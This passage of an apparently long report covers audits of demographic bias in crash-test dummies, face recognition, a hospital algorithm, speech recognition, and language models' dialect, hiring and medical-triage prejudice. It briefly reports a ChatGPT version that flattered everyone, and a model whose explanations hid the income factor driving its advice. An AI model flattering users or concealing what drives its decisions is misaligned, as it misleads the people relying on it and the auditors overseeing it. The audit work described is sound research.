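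The difference is smaller than the older figures suggest. In frontal crashes, women's odds of at least a moderate injury were 46% higher than men's. Their odds of serious injury were 16% higher, which was not statistically significant, and their odds of death were slightly lower. Foot and ankle injuries again stood out, with women's odds more than twice men's.

Records for about 68% of the people were missing at least one piece of information, and the researchers filled the gaps with values from similar cases. They also corrected an earlier version from 2023, which had left people with no injury to a body part out of the analysis of that part. In that version, women's odds were higher about as often as they were lower. The correction shifted the results towards higher odds for women.

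A woman whose leg breaks because a heavy pickup hit her small car is just as injured as one whose leg breaks because her seat belt fitted badly, but the two problems need different remedies. For the first, *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy* (Jermakian, 2022) recommends automatic emergency braking and devices that discourage speeding, neither of which requires a new dummy.

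### The gap in newer cars

Noh and colleagues repeated the 2013 analysis with more recent vehicles. These are their estimates of women's extra risk of death in the front seats, compared with men in similar crashes:

| Model years | Women's extra risk of death | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–2009 | 18.3% | ±1.2 |
| 2010–2020 | 6.3% | ±5.4 |
| 2015–2020 | 2.9% | ±9.8 |

Seat belts could explain part of the change, since people wore them in 83% of the newer vehicles and only 31% of the older ones. But the gap still shrank by about 10 points among belted people alone, so better cars probably explain much of it. The last row is less reassuring than it looks because its margin of error runs from a 7% lower risk for women to a 13% higher one.

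*Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and Bass, 2024) seems to contradict this, reporting a risk of death about 20% higher for women than for men between ages 20 and 40. That figure covers crashes since 1975. For 25-year-olds in crashes from 2010 to 2020, the gap was 11.7%. The recent figures still include many older cars, because the study selected crashes by the year of the crash rather than the age of the car. It also looked at young adults, in whom the gap is widest. Both analyses found a smaller gap in recent data.

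Progress on injuries is less clear. Craig and colleagues found that newer cars were safer for everyone in most comparisons. The ratio of women's odds of injury to men's fell in 21 of 36 comparisons, but only one of those reductions was statistically significant.

### From a scaled-down man to a female dummy

The first crash-test dummies came out of US Air Force research on ejection seats and parachutes, at a time when few women flew. Jermakian describes the present Hybrid III family as their direct descendants. It includes an average-sized man and a 5th-percentile woman, who is smaller than about 95% of women. The female dummy has a woman's dimensions and pelvis but otherwise follows the male design.

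American crash rules began to account for women because of a visible danger. Early airbags inflated hard enough to kill some small women and children who sat close to them. Prasad and Dalmotas (2026), in *Occupant Sex Equity and Vehicle Safety*, trace the response through a change to the frontal crash rule in 1997 and the advanced restraint rule of 2003 to 2006. The federal frontal standard added a small female dummy during this period. IIHS began using one in side tests in 2003, the federal side standard added one in 2007, and the government's star ratings added one from the 2011 model year.

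US regulators did test cars with a female dummy, but it represented a small woman, and much of its anatomy was based on a man's. They had no dummy of an average woman. Many of the best-known frontal tests also continued to use the male dummy as the driver.

In 2015 NHTSA and the manufacturer Humanetics began building prototypes of the THOR-05F, a new crash-test dummy representing a small woman, with a body shape and sensors based on data from women. In a rear-seat test at 56 kilometres an hour, the dummy's chest broke and the engineers lost data. They redesigned it, then ran more than 570 tests to check that different copies gave the same readings in different laboratories. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) dates the redesign to 2022–2024 and the last round of checks to 2024–2025.

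A dummy also needs injury criteria, which convert a force on its chest or ankle into a probability of injury. NHTSA derives these by running matched tests on donated female bodies and the dummy. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) still listed this work as unfinished for the neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis and legs. The companion dummy for side crashes was further behind, with a second redesign of its ribs in production.

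Even minor changes to a crash test dummy require a formal rule. In January 2025, NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy Incorporation by Reference* (2025) revised the existing small female dummy's chest jacket and a box in its spine where loose fasteners could disturb the signal. Carmakers had petitioned for the change.

So some of the delay was hard to avoid, but not all of it. A congressional committee complained in its report on the 2022 budget that NHTSA had been working on advanced dummies for almost 15 years. According to a press release quoted in Alabama Political Reporter (2025), the agency missed several of its own deadlines.

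The government published the THOR-05F's design in November 2025, so carmakers could buy the dummy and experiment with it. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA would consider it for official tests only after a final rule. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* gave 2027 or 2028 as the earliest likely date for that use. The She DRIVES Act, which a Senate committee passed unanimously, would force the agency to act. In June 2026, almost a year after the bill reached the Senate calendar, LegisLetter's *S. 161* still listed it as awaiting a full Senate vote.

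It is uncertain how much the new dummy will help. Jermakian doubts that a smaller version of the current dummy would reveal more about leg injuries, and thinks researchers first need to understand how those injuries happen. Computer models could represent many body types at once. NHTSA reports that height had no significant link to 86% of the injuries Craig and colleagues studied, which is another reason for caution about a very small dummy.

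The best evidence for testing with female dummies concerns whiplash. Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, put average-sized female and male dummies in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4 and simulated a rear impact at 16 kilometres an hour. In real crashes, these seats had protected the two sexes differently. The dummies moved noticeably differently, and results from one could not substitute for results from the other. The experiment covered only two seats, but it shows that testing with only a male dummy can miss differences between the sexes. NHTSA was still studying whether it needed an average-sized female dummy.

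### Five differences between the cases

The table sets the kidney formula and crash protection beside the oximeter.

| | Kidney formula | Crash protection for women | Pulse oximeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of repair | Low | High | Moderate |
| Who could order it | OPTN, for the waiting list | NHTSA or Congress | FDA or Congress |
| Was the harm visible? | Yes, in each patient's file | Mostly in statistics | Only with a blood test |
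| Did an alternative exist? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Did past victims get redress? | Yes, if still waiting | No general scheme | No general scheme |

Changing the kidney formula meant reprogramming laboratory computers and having hospital staff review old records, but it required no new equipment. AllMind AI's *The female crash test dummy has been a long time coming*, a news summary, puts the price of one new dummy at more than $1 million, and redesigning any cars that did badly would cost more. The kidney formula was also public, so anyone could check it, and nobody sold it, so no company stood to lose sales or lawsuits by admitting it was wrong.

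Binding authority helped, but it did not ensure quick action. NHTSA has had binding authority over car safety for decades, unlike the FDA with its oximeter guidance, yet it did not put a female dummy into its standards until the 2000s. It acted when airbags were killing identifiable people. OPTN's power was narrower and easier to use. It could not tell every laboratory which formula to run, but it controlled the transplant waiting list, where the race-based formula did much of its harm, and it could refuse results calculated that way.

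Patients could see the race adjustment in kidney tests more easily than women could see the gap in crash protection. Many laboratory reports printed two kidney estimates side by side, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, so a patient with estimates of 20.9 and 18.0 could see the multiplier's effect. A woman who breaks her ankle in a crash cannot know whether a man in her seat would have escaped injury. Researchers had to compare thousands of crashes to see the difference, and they still disagree about its causes.

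An alternative to the kidney formula was available almost at once, because hospitals could leave out the race multiplier, as some did before 2021. Car safety had only partial substitutes, such as the small Hybrid III dummy. Even so, some carmakers may have done better than the rules required. *Cars are more dangerous for women than men* (Jervis, 2026) reports on a study in which only Volvos protected women as well as men.

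These differences would all favor the same outcome, so we cannot tell from two cases which of them decided it. The crash figures suggest that a gap can narrow before anyone fixes the test that failed to detect it. Better belts, airbags and vehicle structures seem to have helped women more than men, although small female dummies were introduced in the same years and may have contributed.

In the kidney case, the network could restore lost waiting time by changing a date in a database. But the order covered only Black candidates who had joined the list before the ban of July 2022. It could not help people who had died waiting, or people whose doctors had never referred them because their estimated kidney function looked too high.

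## Audits of face recognition, speech recognition and a hospital algorithm (2018 to 2026)

A company that sells AI as an online service can update the model on its own computers, and every customer gets the new version at once. Subgroup failures in these systems should therefore be easier to fix than those in monitors or cars, which have to be replaced. Since 2018 researchers have looked for such failures through audits, which are tests of a deployed system by people who did not build it. Some companies corrected their products within months of an audit. But British police were still using an algorithm to search for suspects in November 2026, although the government knew by March 2024 that the algorithm's error rates were unequal.

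### Guessing gender from a photograph

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ offered services that guessed whether the person in a photograph was a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the three services on 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They graded each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and counted errors separately for men and women with darker and lighter skin.

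The services misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A customer could easily have missed this gap, because Microsoft's service was right about 94% of the time overall. Buolamwini and Gebru also found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two face datasets that researchers used to measure progress, close to the 85% share that Benner and colleagues estimate for oximeter calibration.

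*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits and added systems from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
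| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Microsoft and Face++ nearly closed the gap, while IBM halved its error rate. IBM also ran its own test on similar portraits and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. The two tests were not identical, but a customer who relied on IBM's figure would have expected about a fifth of the errors that Raji and Buolamwini found.

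This is some of the best evidence that publicly naming companies leads them to fix failures. Three competitors improved in the same short period, and they improved most on the group the audit had singled out. If face analysis had been getting better everywhere, Amazon, which had plenty of engineers, would presumably have improved too.

The comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from naming the companies. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their error rates might also have been falling, from an even higher level. The auditors did not choose the named companies at random. The first measurements date from spring 2017, long before publication, so part of the improvement could have come before the companies knew about the audit. The companies also knew that the auditors had used formal portraits of politicians, and could have tuned their services to such photographs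 while improving them less for ordinary snapshots.

Naming a company in an audit does not always bring quick change, as Amazon's reaction shows. When the second audit appeared in January 2019, Amazon disputed it, arguing in part that guessing gender is a different task from recognising a person. The figures are now out of date. After improving their products, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition and analysis in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the function that guessed gender.

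### Finding a person in a database

Amazon was right that the tasks differ. Face recognition software compares two photographs and scores how alike they are. In one-to-one matching, it checks, for example, whether a traveller is the person pictured in a passport. In a one-to-many search, it looks for an unknown face in a database, and a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. It reported that most performed differently across demographic groups. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In searches, African American women had higher false match rates. But a few developers had supplied very accurate search algorithms with no detectable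 difference in false matches, according to the NIST summary reprinted by Explore AI Ethics (2019). A police force that wanted a search tool without this fault could therefore probably have found one by 2019.

NIST has continued its testing, and its web page *FRTE Demographics* compares one-to-one algorithms by how much their errors vary with age, sex and race. NIST updated the page's main table in March 2025. Buyers of oximeters never had such a table. But developers submit algorithms voluntarily, and NIST sets no pass mark. In slides on algorithms delivered between 2017 and 2026, NIST describes the gains in accuracy as broad and durable, and names the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. Buyers who installed a poor algorithm years ago don't benefit from better ones until it is replaced.

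Errors of this kind had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. Regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, which protects its customers but does not correct the software. The ban came after the software had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

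### The threshold that British police raised and then lowered

Police across the United Kingdom share a face search that compares a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone, with photographs of people held in custody. The database holds about 19 million photographs, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office added the search in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the ministry's own tests in 2022 found more false matches for women than for men, and performance that varied by race.

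The Home Office then commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory mixed photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with about 180,000 custody photographs divided equally among six groups by sex and ethnicity. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and another 3,914 after removing the matching photograph, so that any result would be wrong.

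The software returns only people whose similarity score is above a threshold. It misses more of the people the police want when the threshold is high, and returns more people who merely look like them when it is low. The figures below, in percent, come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white men | False match, white women | False match, Black men | False match, Black women |
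|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 8.4 | 14.9 | 26.8 | 71.6 |

Newspapers reported that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, which is the ratio at a threshold of 0.80. That ratio is uncertain because the rate for white women rests on only about one false match, in roughly 800 searches. The rate for Black women is more certain, at between 5 and 15%. The ratio is also a poor measure of harm, because at a threshold of 0.70 it falls to about five while the gap between the two groups' false match rates grows from 10 percentage points to 57.

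A false match usually puts someone with a custody photograph at risk, rather than the person in the CCTV picture. The laboratory weighted its searches to match the people police arrest, of whom about 1% are Black women and 69% white men. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women accounted for 9% of the top-ranked false matches and white men for 29%. Unlike the test database, the real one does not contain equal numbers of each group, so the true shares will differ. It is also about a hundred times larger, so it is much more likely to contain a lookalike.

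In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) dates the first findings to March 2024. Police chiefs heard about them in September, and the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. It reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey found in the council's documents that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000.

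The council had a serious argument, because a missed match can leave a violent offender free and the rules require a trained operator and an investigating officer to look at every result before anyone acts on it. Pete Fussey, who had reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience was a weak reason to override fundamental rights.

The laboratory's figures don't show how many of the lost results were correct matches. On its photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only 7 percentage points of the correct matches, far too few to explain a drop from 56% to 14%. One possible explanation is that CCTV pictures are much worse than the test portraits, so correct matches often score low and the police missed many real suspects at the higher threshold. Another is that a large part of the 56% was false, and the police mostly avoided wasted work.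 Forces could find out by following up a sample of old searches and counting how many of the results at each score were correct.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces use. But the Home Office has written that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's table, that implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false-match rate for Black women is at least 9.9%. The Home Office's description of the fault as arising "in a limited set of circumstances" therefore seems to understate it.

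It published the test in December 2025, 21 months after it had seen the first results. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of the bias only the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given their regular contact. Buolamwini and Gebru could publish when their paper was ready, but the National Physical Laboratory was working for the system's owner, which decided when to release the results.

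As of November 2025, police forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches. Russell Webster, summarising a parliamentary briefing, writes that retrospective search was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

Essex Police, by contrast, paused its use of live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, after a Cambridge study found racial bias, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The study, published in March 2026, found that the force's cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than those from other groups. This higher accuracy is unfair because a Black person on the watchlist is more likely to be caught than a white one. The National Physical Laboratory also tested the Essex system and found a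 difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant, according to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026).

The national search was still in use, and still biased, when the police inspectorate reported on it on 11 November 2026. The Home Office had asked the inspectors to check whether the bias had affected anyone. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a Guardian article, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and needed further checks. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches and taken inappropriate action. Some users had also searched with pictures that were blurred or showed several people. These findings weaken the main defence of the low threshold, which was that trained people would catch the software's mistakes.

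The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory has tested it. Wilding and Boffey reported in 2025 that the Home Office expected it to be working in 2026, but in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office now promises it to forces "from next year". If that date holds, the fix will arrive about three years after the first findings.

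The Home Office says the new algorithm has settings that give high accuracy with no significant difference between groups. The old one also had a setting, 0.90, that produced no false matches for anybody in the test, but the police went back to a lower one. A better algorithm should lose fewer correct matches at a strict setting, which makes that setting easier to accept, but the police still choose. According to another ministerial answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces and the Home Office issues no guidance on it. In November 2026 the government announced that it would create a watchdog able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and would make independent bias testing a clear requirement. Both measures still need legislation.

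### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

A widely used American hospital algorithm failed in a different way from face search, which gives wrong answers. Its predictions were fairly accurate, but it predicted the wrong thing. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses, and they use software to choose who might benefit. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product at a large teaching hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

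The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Sicker people generally cost more, but cost also depends on how much care people get. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had poorer access to doctors and trusted them less. The algorithm learned this pattern and gave Black patients lower scores than their health justified.

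The hospital automatically put patients who scored in the top 3% forward for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally sick patients had been treated alike, the Black share of those put forward would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses, so the researchers also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results, and again found Black patients sicker at the same score. If anything, missing diagnoses would mean the true gap is larger.

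An ordinary accuracy check would not have found this, because the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Outsiders could not have found it either. Anyone could pay to send photographs to Microsoft's face service, but Obermeyer and colleagues needed both the algorithm's scores and the medical records of the same patients, much as an oximeter study needs arterial blood samples to check the device's readings.

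The researchers took the result to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than they would have had if they were as healthy as white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, and they did not have to collect new data or add race to the model.

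The 84% result comes from stored records. It shows that a repair was available and took little work, and the company's own analysis makes the fault hard to dispute. It does not show how many hospitals switched to the new version, or whether more Black patients got into the programmes afterwards. In October 2019, New York's regulators told the product's owner, UnitedHealth, to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm was free of racial bias. Its subsidiary Optum answered that the cost prediction was only one of many pieces of information the product gave to doctors. To establish that the repair reached patients, somebody would have to follow Raji and Buolamwini's example and retest the product in use, which requires a hospital willing to open its records a second time.

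### Transcribing Black and white speakers

Speech recognition has a simple measure of failure, the word error rate. A person transcribes a recording correctly, and the researcher counts how many words the software got wrong:

word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) compared speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The researchers used nearly 20 hours of clips from recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matching the speakers by age and sex. On average, the services got 35% of the words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. All five services made more errors for Black speakers, so customers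 could reduce errors by choosing a better service but could not avoid the disparity.

The Black and white speakers were interviewed in different places and may have talked about different things, so the researchers compared short phrases that a Black and a white speaker had both said word for word. The services still made about twice as many errors on the Black speakers' versions. This suggests that the errors came from the part of the software that interprets sound, and that the companies had trained it on recordings with too few Black speakers.

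If so, more varied training data is a better remedy for speech recognition than for oximeters, which use a single calibration curve for every patient. A speech model has at least millions of adjustable values and can learn several pronunciations of the same word. In 2025 Howard University and Google announced a collection of 600 hours of African American English, recorded from speakers across the United States to provide such training data.

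Later tests show that bigger and newer models did not remove the gap by themselves. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) tested four models trained on large amounts of untranscribed speech. All of them did worse on African American Vernacular English than on mainstream American English, and they made more errors on sentences with more of the dialect's features. These were research models, so the result is only indirect evidence about the five services in the first audit.

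In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's Whisper transcribed most recordings well, but in about 1% of them it added whole phrases that nobody had spoken. A low average error rate can hide this fault. It occurred in 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke, and 1.2% of recordings from other speakers. Long silences seemed to trigger it, and people with aphasia pause more.

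None of these tests measures the racial gap in the services that companies sell in 2026. The 2020 figures are certainly out of date, since all five companies have replaced their models since then, probably with lower error rates for everyone. But the ratio between the groups' error rates could be unchanged. If error rates fell to 10% for Black speakers and 5% for white speakers, both groups would have a much better product, but Black speakers would still have twice as many errors to correct.

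## Failures found in language models and medical AI, and the rules meant to force repair (2023 to 2026)

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting the next word in huge collections of text. That text contains a lot of racism, and developers train their models not to repeat it. In 2024 researchers reported that this training had made models' statements about Black people polite but had not removed a prejudice against people who write in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In early 2026 Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam tested 19 models, most of them newer than those in the 2024 study, and found the same prejudice in all of them. By contrast, when a version of ChatGPT flattered everyone, OpenAI withdrew it within days.

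### Two versions of the same tweet

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, borrowed a technique from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. Comparing the two probabilities gives each adjective a score:

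score = log(probability after the dialect version ÷ probability after the standard version)

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the dialect version and 0.1% after the standard one, its score is log 2, or about 0.7. The prompt never mentions race and both versions mean the same thing, so a consistent difference has to come from the dialect.

The team tested 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4. The adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Checking the model only by asking it about race would therefore have missed the bias.

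Hofmann and colleagues then set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. Overall, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In murder cases, the death sentence rates were 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. Real courts consider more than one tweet, so these figures don't predict how often a real decision would change, but they suggest that the prejudice can affect models' decisions as well as the adjectives they associate with speakers.

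Two common remedies did not work. Larger models handled the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Training on human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer, mainly changed what the model wrote openly about race. GPT-3 had no such training, but its successor, GPT-3.5, did. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the rating of the adjectives produced for African Americans rose from −0.2 with GPT-3 to 1.0 with GPT-3.5. The rating of those for people who used the dialect moved only from −1.1 to −1.0, a change small enough to be chance.

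Hofmann and colleagues think that developers recognise and remove open racism but have no measures against prejudice about dialect. Training may also contribute to this prejudice. Developers often use reward models, programs that score a model's answers in place of human raters. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models steer towards mainstream white English and away from African American English.

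### Developers seem to have fixed the bias that was easiest to see

Some employers use language models to screen job applications. Researchers can test these models the way economists have long tested employers, by submitting identical applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates each, asking whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

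OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in May 2023, favoured typically white names over typically Black ones by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier field experiment found at 108 large American employers. Of the 13 tested models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. The study included only one model from 2023, so it can't show whether early models in general favoured white candidates. But among OpenAI's own models, the gap shifted to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in July 2024, and there was no clear gap in March 2026.

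*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports a similar reversal with names. All 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average. Törnberg then gave the same models 35 short texts in both dialects and asked yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

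| Question | Average change (percentage points) | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The first row is the weakest evidence of prejudice, because a person could call casual writing unprofessional without thinking less of the writer. The answers about intelligence and hireability are stronger evidence, because both versions of each text had the same content. Törnberg made the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may be less natural than real speech. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since the test.

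Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors could most easily find. A model that scores "Lakisha" below "Emily" on the same CV is easier to spot than one that is prejudiced about dialect. This explanation fits the results, but neither Törnberg nor Gao and colleagues could see what the companies had changed in training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) offers more direct evidence from 29 models. It found that alignment, the training meant to make a model's behaviour acceptable, raised the hiring odds of Black and female candidates but lowered those of disabled candidates.

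The prejudice also extends beyond the United States. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, scored adjectives that matter to landlords, neighbours and flatmates in ten downloadable models. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse traits than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English did better than standard American English when the prompt concerned tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal. The researchers used a language model to write the Nigerian versions and had two native speakers check them. They measured probabilities rather than decisions about housing.

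### Medical advice that depends on who is asking

In April 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a test of nine language models in *Nature Medicine*. They presented each of 1,000 emergency department cases with 32 different patient backgrounds, keeping the medical details the same. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for patients described as LGBTQIA+ as for others. They were also more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black or homeless.

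Identical symptoms should not lead to different tests because of a patient's income. Extra care does not always help patients. An unnecessary scan exposes a patient to radiation or expense, and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can distract from the illness that brought them in.

Newer tests have found less evidence that stating a patient's race changes the advice. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations. Each case appeared with eight combinations of race and sex, either stated or suggested through a name. Chance alone would make about 69 of the study's 1,386 comparisons significant at the usual 5% level. After correction for the number of comparisons, no difference remained statistically significant. Estimates of the patient's pain differed by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

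The evidence on opioids is less reassuring, because in one part of the study Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended them. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same white male patient, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and how the researchers ran it. A hospital could therefore choose a model that has no detectable racial bias but gives all its patients poor advice.

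A test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, also found no detectable effect of race or gender, but TechBriefly (2026) notes that the results could not rule out medically important differences. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the test the first independent safety evaluation of the service. The service directed patients to less urgent care than they needed in 52% of true emergencies.

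Income still affects the triage advice that some current models give. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same account of a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong added one sentence about the patient's circumstances and asked each model 30 times whether the patient should go to an emergency department. These are the lowest and highest rates of "yes" for each model.

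| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% (lives in a "nicer" postcode) | 73% (uninsured, or in public housing) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% (private insurance) | 100% (uninsured) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% (two jobs, no insurance) | 100% (uninsured) |

Wong concludes that all three models send poorer patients to emergency care more often. The table supports this for Gemini and Claude, but not for GPT-5.4-mini, which sent the patient with two jobs and no insurance there least often.

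A doctor might reasonably send an uninsured patient to an emergency department, because those in the United States must treat people who cannot pay. Wong accepts this but points out that these symptoms need urgent attention in anyone, so the models were failing the richer patients. A postal code alone also changed Gemini's advice. It recommended emergency care for 75.1% of patients from poor areas and 63.7% of those from rich ones, but none of its explanations mentioned money or location, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the difference.

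The experiment used a single set of symptoms, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also doesn't contradict the study by Omar and colleagues, in which richer patients got more scans, because a model can send poorer patients to hospital more often and still recommend fewer tests for them.

How patients describe their illness can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) took 1,000 questions from medical exams and had an AI model retell each case three ways: as a doctor would write it, as a patient with money worries might tell it, and as a patient might tell it in terms of family and tradition. Twelve downloadable models then answered the questions. Their average error rate rose from 36.5% for the clinical version to 46.2% for the patients' versions. In one case, a patient with dementia said they did not see "phantoms or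 spirits that are not there", but most of the models chose a form of dementia known for causing hallucinations.

Three doctors checked 100 of the cases and found that the retellings kept all the facts. But the patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and the doctors found them less realistic, so the size of the effect in real conversations is uncertain. All 12 models were also fairly small.

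### A failure that every user could see

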